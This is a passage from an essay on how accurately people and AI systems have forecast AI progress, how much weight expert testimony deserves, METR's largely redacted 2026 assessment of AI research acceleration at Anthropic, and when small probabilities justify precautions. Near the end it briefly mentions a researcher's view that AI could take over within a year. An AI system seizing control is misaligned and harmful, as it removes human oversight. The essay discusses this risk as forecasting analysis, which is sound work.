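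Forecasts of other measures have been too high. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's combined forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts had no overall bias.

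The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Metaculus used a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the whole range earns zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress. One used a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The number of papers over six months, also used as a measure, may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

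The median forecaster did much better in a survey about 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several of the scores that respondents were trying to predict. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results a year later.

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
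|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
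| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI considers the median forecast mostly right on the benchmarks. It was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and much too low on Cybench. Epoch AI also called OSWorld fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but measured against the later figure of 72.6%, forecasters expected only about three-quarters of the improvement. Still, the errors went in both directions, unlike in the Persuasion Tournament.

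These respondents came mostly from the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, so they weren't a cross-section of experts, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They forecast FrontierMath scores much more accurately than the expert panel did. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while most of the panel, answering at least seven months later, expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026.

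Within the survey, people who expected AGI by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected it later, who did slightly better if anything. Epoch AI points out that two people can forecast the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. This is the main disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. As in the Persuasion Tournament, we can't use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run view to trust.

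Respondents did worst on the companies' revenue, which they underestimated partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Respondents often expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion. Respondents also overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow, as it hardly rose.

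The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecast of the chance of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate. The outcome alone is weak evidence for that, because things with a 30% chance happen often, but the respondents' written reasons also support it, since many doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

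### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb for those leaders' forecasts, he suggests that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

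| Question | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panelists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, average lower | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most about 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
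| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* scenario $38 billion | Anthropic about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Researchers about 2054, Todd 7% by end of 2027 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most expected none | None |

Todd also grades his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

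He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong way. When a score is low and growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Three doublings take a score from 2% to 16%, while someone who adds two points each time expects only 8%.

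Todd couldn't have designed the panel's questions to suit his conclusion, because he didn't write them and the panelists answered before anyone knew the results. But he chose which results to discuss, and most of them concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. Forecasters expected too much growth in computing power and papers in the Metaculus tournament, and they overestimated public concern about threefold in the survey about 2025. Todd himself says most people were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment. His evidence supports the claim that forecasters underestimated what AI could do and what customers would pay for it, but it doesn't show that they underestimated AI's effects on society.

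The questions also overlap. Anyone who expected the faster trend to end would have forecast too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, so the three misses provide little more evidence than one. If progress slows in 2027, a similar set of questions could make the same people look too optimistic.

Collections of public predictions give nearly the opposite result. All but one of the failed predictions in Jessica Taylor's list and the AI Forecast Ledger were too optimistic about AI, and company leaders (Amodei, Musk and Altman) made three of the four in the ledger. Both results can be right, because a panel also includes people who expect little from AI and would never have volunteered a prediction.

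Todd's rule for company leaders fits Amodei's three-to-six-month prediction about code, but only if Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Anthropic reported a 90% share 18 months after the prediction, which is just inside Todd's range.

The rule is also ambiguous for longer forecasts. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, about 23 months ahead. Multiplying that wait by up to three gives a range from early 2027 to the end of 2030, while adding up to a year gives early 2028 at the latest. Todd's evidence covers only 18 months, which is too short to show which version is better. It also can't show whether leaders whose benchmark forecasts were slightly too early will be slightly too early about AGI.

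*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. Todd says that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, somewhat faster than Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they graded it themselves. Its capability forecasts were closer than the median expert's, even though many people considered the scenario extreme. Its revenue forecasts were too low.

### AI systems as forecasters

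AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments. The best are usually language models with extra software for researching questions and estimating probabilities. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. In 2024 expert forecasters beat the best model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

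Metaculus runs a separate contest between teams of AI systems ("bots") and its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' score against the professionals, where zero means the two did equally well. The score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, but −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The last gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual humans may still be ahead, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

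Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he gives the example of Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first place, though he compares such contests to exhibition matches.

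Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals. The institute has to estimate statistically how the 2024 participants would have done on later questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable every month.

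The company also thinks that the questions favour machines. Many can be answered from databases of prices, temperatures or sports results, including some "market questions" about real-world events, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also says that many superforecasters consider AI weaker on geopolitical questions with little data.

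Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its input. A system that repeats the market price will score well wherever there is a good market, but it adds no new information and can't help where no market exists. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasons cited market prices.

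Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. It cites September 2025, when they put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. That case alone is weak evidence, because forecasting 100% instead of 92% reduced the log penalty by only 0.08. If the cut hadn't come, the penalty for forecasting 100% would have been infinite.

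The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old human scores, because the professionals and the bots answer the same new questions in the same season. Good Judgment cites Metaculus to support its case, saying that the professionals had won every quarterly contest by a large margin. That fairly described most results up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 contests were nearly ties. The objection about question types still applies, because these contests also use short-term questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, than on ordinary ones in the institute's tests about a year earlier.

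AI systems that make forecasts have also been too cautious about AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's model solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September.

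## How much an expert's claim should count

Most people can't check for themselves whether AI is about to transform society, so they have to decide how much to believe the people who say it is. They can treat such a claim like any other evidence and use its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule to decide how much to change their beliefs.

Suppose a listener gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving within three years. The head of an AI company would announce that it was coming 95% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. An outside evaluator would publish a report supporting the claim 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. These percentages are illustrative.

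| What the listener hears | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company head announces it | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 3% |
| The company head doesn't announce it | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.3% |
| The evaluator supports it | 50% | 5% | 10 | 17% |
| The evaluator doesn't support it | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 1% |

The announcement hardly changes her estimate, because the company head would probably have made it whether or not it was true. She would learn much more if he stayed silent. If he and the evaluator worked independently, she could multiply their likelihood ratios and reach an estimate of 24%. If the evaluator only repeated the company's figures, her estimate should stay near 3%.

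Nobody knows these percentages for a real speaker. They depend on whether the speaker is in a position to know and whether the speaker would say what they believe.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she doesn't understand. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use:

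1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice often can't follow the arguments, but she can notice when one expert answers an objection and the other ignores it. This is useful, though it partly reflects debating skill. Agreement among other experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently, because experts who adopt one another's views can create a false consensus.

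Credentials are little help in judging claims about AI timelines. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky writes that the subject draws on machine learning, neuroscience, economic history and probability, and that no job or degree makes someone an expert on it. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned many of the technical reports he relied on, and he later joined Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI, so a novice who could judge credentials perfectly would still be left with several answers.

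Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue can be checked in the same way, but forecasts of AGI can't. The forecasting tournaments also showed that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree completely about what follows.

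### Regularity and feedback

Experts often can't explain why they believe something. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, admired their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players, firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, because people feel just as sure when the conditions don't hold.

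Some AI forecasting comes close to meeting them. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She got this feedback after seven weeks, whereas a forecaster of AGI may wait decades. But the feedback was unclear, because METR had so few tasks of that length that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The problem has probably got worse since. In November, METR researchers wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research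 were both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

People can also be wrong about work they do every day. In METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. They found out quickly whether their code worked, but never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but developers in 2026 still don't see that comparison.

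Kahneman and Klein note that professionals can have real skill at some parts of their job and none at others, without knowing where the boundary is. A researcher at an AI company who has watched hundreds of training runs may be able to tell within the first few hours that something is wrong with one, but no one has similar experience with economies adopting AGI. The researcher's opinion should therefore count for a lot on whether the next model will be better, and for much less on how it will affect employment.

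### Interests, selection and cost

A commercial interest weakens testimony because it makes the speaker more likely to make a claim even if it is false. Karnofsky compares relying on AI developers for forecasts with asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies have some relevant knowledge, but forecasting isn't their business. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

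How much to discount experts' claims should depend on how accurate their past claims were. Recent evidence supports a modest discount for short-run claims about what AI can do. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, so a listener who allowed for some delay would have done better than one who ignored them completely. That record doesn't cover claims about AI transforming society.

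Self-selection is harder to correct for, because it can affect honest people. Suppose that 10% of people are inclined to expect AGI soon whatever the evidence, and that they are five times as likely as everyone else to go into AI research. They would then make up 36% of the field, so a survey of researchers would find a large group expecting AGI soon even if the research gave no reason to. Changes of mind are better evidence, because selection could explain why many AI experts expect AGI early, but not why the same members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026.

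Sceptics have interests too. A professor who has argued for years that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed if they succeeded, and a writer known for deflating hype has readers who expect more of the same. An academic who warns of an upheaval that doesn't come may look foolish, but one who fails to warn of a real upheaval will have made the same mistake as many others.

Statements count for more when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep such shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he means what he says about AI, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

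Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 is less clear-cut. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly while Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share listing ever. People selling a product don't normally ask to slow its development. But he asked the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt a leading company less than slowing down alone, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it.

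Discounting a claim because of the speaker's motives works against everybody. Company leaders want investors, safety researchers want funding, sceptics want readers, and evaluators want companies to keep giving them access. Someone who has already decided what to believe can always find a motive on the other side. C. S. Lewis mocked this habit in the 1940s as "Bulverism", which means assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain how he came to be wrong.

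An expert's motive matters only if it changes how likely the expert is to make a claim when it is false, and a listener should apply that test to people she agrees with too. Motives also matter only when she is relying on the expert's word. A listener who can check more of the evidence needs to know less about the expert. If a computer has checked a proof, for example, nobody needs to ask what the mathematician stood to gain.

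### "No fire alarm"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that anyone who waits for leading experts to agree that AGI is near may wait too long. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he produced one. Yudkowsky reasons that if the people doing the work can be so wrong about it, everyone else will be even more surprised.

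Yudkowsky also has a psychological explanation. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm is useful partly because it makes leaving the room socially acceptable. Yudkowsky expects no event in AI to have this effect, so he thinks researchers will keep taking their cue from colleagues who appear calm.

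He once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. AI reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the two years were up. So the panellist was right, but by a much smaller margin than someone who thinks AGI is decades away might expect.

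Yudkowsky chose his historical examples knowing how they ended, which weakens his argument. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, and it still hasn't arrived. In 1989 most physicists dismissed the announcement of cold fusion, and they were right. Fermi's remark is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because he gave the chain reaction a 10% chance, and things given a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time.

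The likelihood ratio of an expert's denial is how often experts deny events that are about to happen, divided by how often they deny events that aren't. Yudkowsky's examples are all denials of events that were about to happen. Suppose that leading experts deny 80% of the breakthroughs that are about to happen and 95% of those that aren't. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and lowers a 2% estimate only to 1.7%. With these figures, Yudkowsky is right that the denial is nearly worthless, but they are guesses, and we can't get better ones from his examples.

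Surveys are a fairer sample of expert forecasts, because the researchers answered every question before anyone knew the results. As a group, they forecast well in 2016, but their 2024 forecast for famous open mathematics problems was decades too late. Experts usually foresee what is about to happen in their own field, but they are sometimes badly wrong.

A single example is enough to support Yudkowsky's narrower claim that experts can deny an event shortly before it happens, so waiting for them to agree isn't safe. Karnofsky similarly doesn't see how a true hypothesis could ever go from the fringe to being accepted if everyone ignored hypotheses that lacked consensus.

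### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 many people who follow AI closely changed their forecasts because of one piece of testimony. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the closest anyone has come to the outside evaluator's report in the example, although it covers the pace of Anthropic's research, not the arrival of transformative AI.

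According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI, but didn't try out Anthropic's unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them.

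Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on missing evidence.

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
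| How fast is progress? | About twice the old rate overall, and 1.9 times on a combined benchmark index | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty | Reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause |
| Will anything hold it back? | METR saw no bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts |

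The public benchmark figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its recent pace look more impressive than it is. A reader who relied only on the published numbers could reasonably believe in a speed-up of 1.4, but to believe in a doubling she would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence she can't see.

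There are good reasons to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

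However, METR needs the companies' permission to do this work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

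The episode also shows that an AI company can have a reason to understate its progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A factor of two is part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to prefer a lower number in a risk report. Someone who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have guessed that the public figure was too high.

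*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its share listing, in which the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. This is better evidence than an interview, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing. It still isn't very strong evidence, because companies use these filings to list everything that might go wrong.

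### The AI 2027 team changes its forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of them had written *AI 2027*. METR's report was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts.

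Their forecasts had moved in both directions before this. The original scenario had AI taking over coding in 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was late 2029, and in April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

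Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74.) They judged this to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was behind schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

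If a trusted model gave some evidence a very low probability, a forecaster who sees that evidence should doubt both the model and the evidence. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% would start with odds of 4 to 96 on the speed-up. To become 80% confident in it, they would need METR's estimate to be 96 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't. It is hard to believe that any report is such strong evidence, let alone this one, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3. So anyone who accepts the estimate must think the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues do think so, but they couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why.

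This affects how much weight to give their new dates. They got their earliest median, February 2027, by keeping only the runs of the old model that matched a speed-up of 1.7. That forecast relies on the part of the model that had seemed least likely, and assumes that whatever went wrong elsewhere doesn't matter there. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of their data, including METR's estimates and Anthropic's figures on its own staff and research, so they aren't fully independent.

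Not everyone was surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that insiders at the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up and the situation was alarming. He asks why anyone expected their secret information to show anything else, and thinks that people who changed their views a lot had made a mistake earlier. He is partly right. If insiders would have sounded alarmed whatever their data showed, outsiders were right to discount them and wait for METR. But anyone who thought the insiders were sincere and well informed should have changed their view sooner. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

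Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the redacted evidence, argues that a doubling means much more than it seems to. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power, and the growth in computing power hadn't sped up. Algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

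rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, the company's staff estimated about twelve times.

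The match is less impressive than it looks. Cotra's method could have given four or fifteen with slightly different assumptions. The staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already called an earlier figure of four very unlikely on one straightforward reading. Cotra also takes METR's conclusion as her starting point, so her essay explains what the doubling would mean but isn't independent evidence for it.

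### What a sceptic can reply

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the speed-up. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use a great deal of computing power for experiments. If that use grew faster, AI deserves less credit for the speed-up, which may not reinforce itself the way Lifland and colleagues expect.

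Tadepalli also objects that the report concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether this would quickly lead to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually think it wouldn't, for example because AI companies lack data from other kinds of work. He is right that METR's evidence doesn't address this disagreement, but it should still raise most sceptics' estimates somewhat. Suppose a sceptic gave automated research a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance of leading to superintelligence by then if it did, which makes 2% overall. If METR's report persuades her to raise the 20% to 60%, the overall chance becomes 6%, even if her view of the second step stays the same. It can't go above 10% without evidence about that step.

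Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's figures on real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend imply time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are above 100. METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's conclusion was explicitly about well-specified tasks. AI could be improving twice as fast on work that a computer can grade and still be struggling with vague, messy projects. It therefore matters a great deal how much of AI research is messy, and METR's published evidence doesn't settle that.

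Tom Davidson, who built the model based on years of failure, took a position in between. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he judged it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that a runaway acceleration will follow. A doubling without a shortage of computing power is evidence against economists who expected such a shortage to limit progress almost immediately. It doesn't rule out a shortage that limits progress later, which he had always found more plausible.

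Other well-known people revised their views in the same fortnight. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a risk of AI taking over within a year. A listener who has already taken METR's report into account shouldn't count each of these as a new report. Christiano may know things she doesn't, and he is probably better at judging what a doubling implies. But as far as he and Patel were reacting to METR, they were relying on the same redacted evidence, which their statements don't make any easier to check.

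## Acting on a small probability

After weighing the testimony, a listener might give transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within three years. She may still have good reason to prepare for it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. What she should do depends on the probability, how much money and effort a precaution takes, and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

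Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss of L, which otherwise has probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking if C is less than pL, or:

p > C / L

Say a hospital faces a 5% chance that hackers using AI will shut it down next year, at a cost of $100 million. Offline copies of its records would cost $200,000, so the threshold is 0.2% and the hospital should pay for them. Replacing all its computer systems would cost $30 million, which makes the threshold 30%, so it shouldn't do that. The managers should buy the copies although they are 95% sure that they won't need them. If the copies would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 2%, still below 5%. (A hospital that couldn't survive the loss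 might reasonably pay more than the rule allows, as most buyers of insurance do.)

People who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups should accept a precaution that is worth taking even at a risk below 0.12%, and reject one that is worth taking only at a risk above 20%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. So even the sceptics have a reason to support precautions that stay useful for a long time.

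The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He thinks the editors made the same mistake as the managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after engineers had warned them about the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole human species, Price suggests a risk limit of about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per airline flight.

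Price's slogan leaves out C, the cost of the precaution. A larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify acting, but a more expensive precaution raises it. Reading the warnings and paying some people to investigate them costs little, so he has a good case against the editorial. Halting AI development would sacrifice far more, including any medical treatments that AI would have helped to find, so justifying it requires a correspondingly higher probability.

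### Taleb and Tetlock

Forecasting tournaments measure how well people estimate p. Nassim Taleb argues that this skill is little help when nobody knows how large L will be. His main opponent is his one-time co-author Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research team identified the first superforecasters.

Taleb and Tetlock's *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) separates yes-or-no predictions ("binaries") from exposures whose size can vary ("vanilla"). An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the First World War as an example. A few people foresaw a war between the great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, retells Taleb's favourite financial example. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley hedged against a "collapse" in property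 prices. The hedge would have worked in a modest decline, but the bank lost $10 billion in the larger one that occurred.

A good forecaster can also lose money by betting on the outcome she thinks most likely. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, it falls by 1.1% on average. The trader would then lose nine bets out of ten but make money on average.

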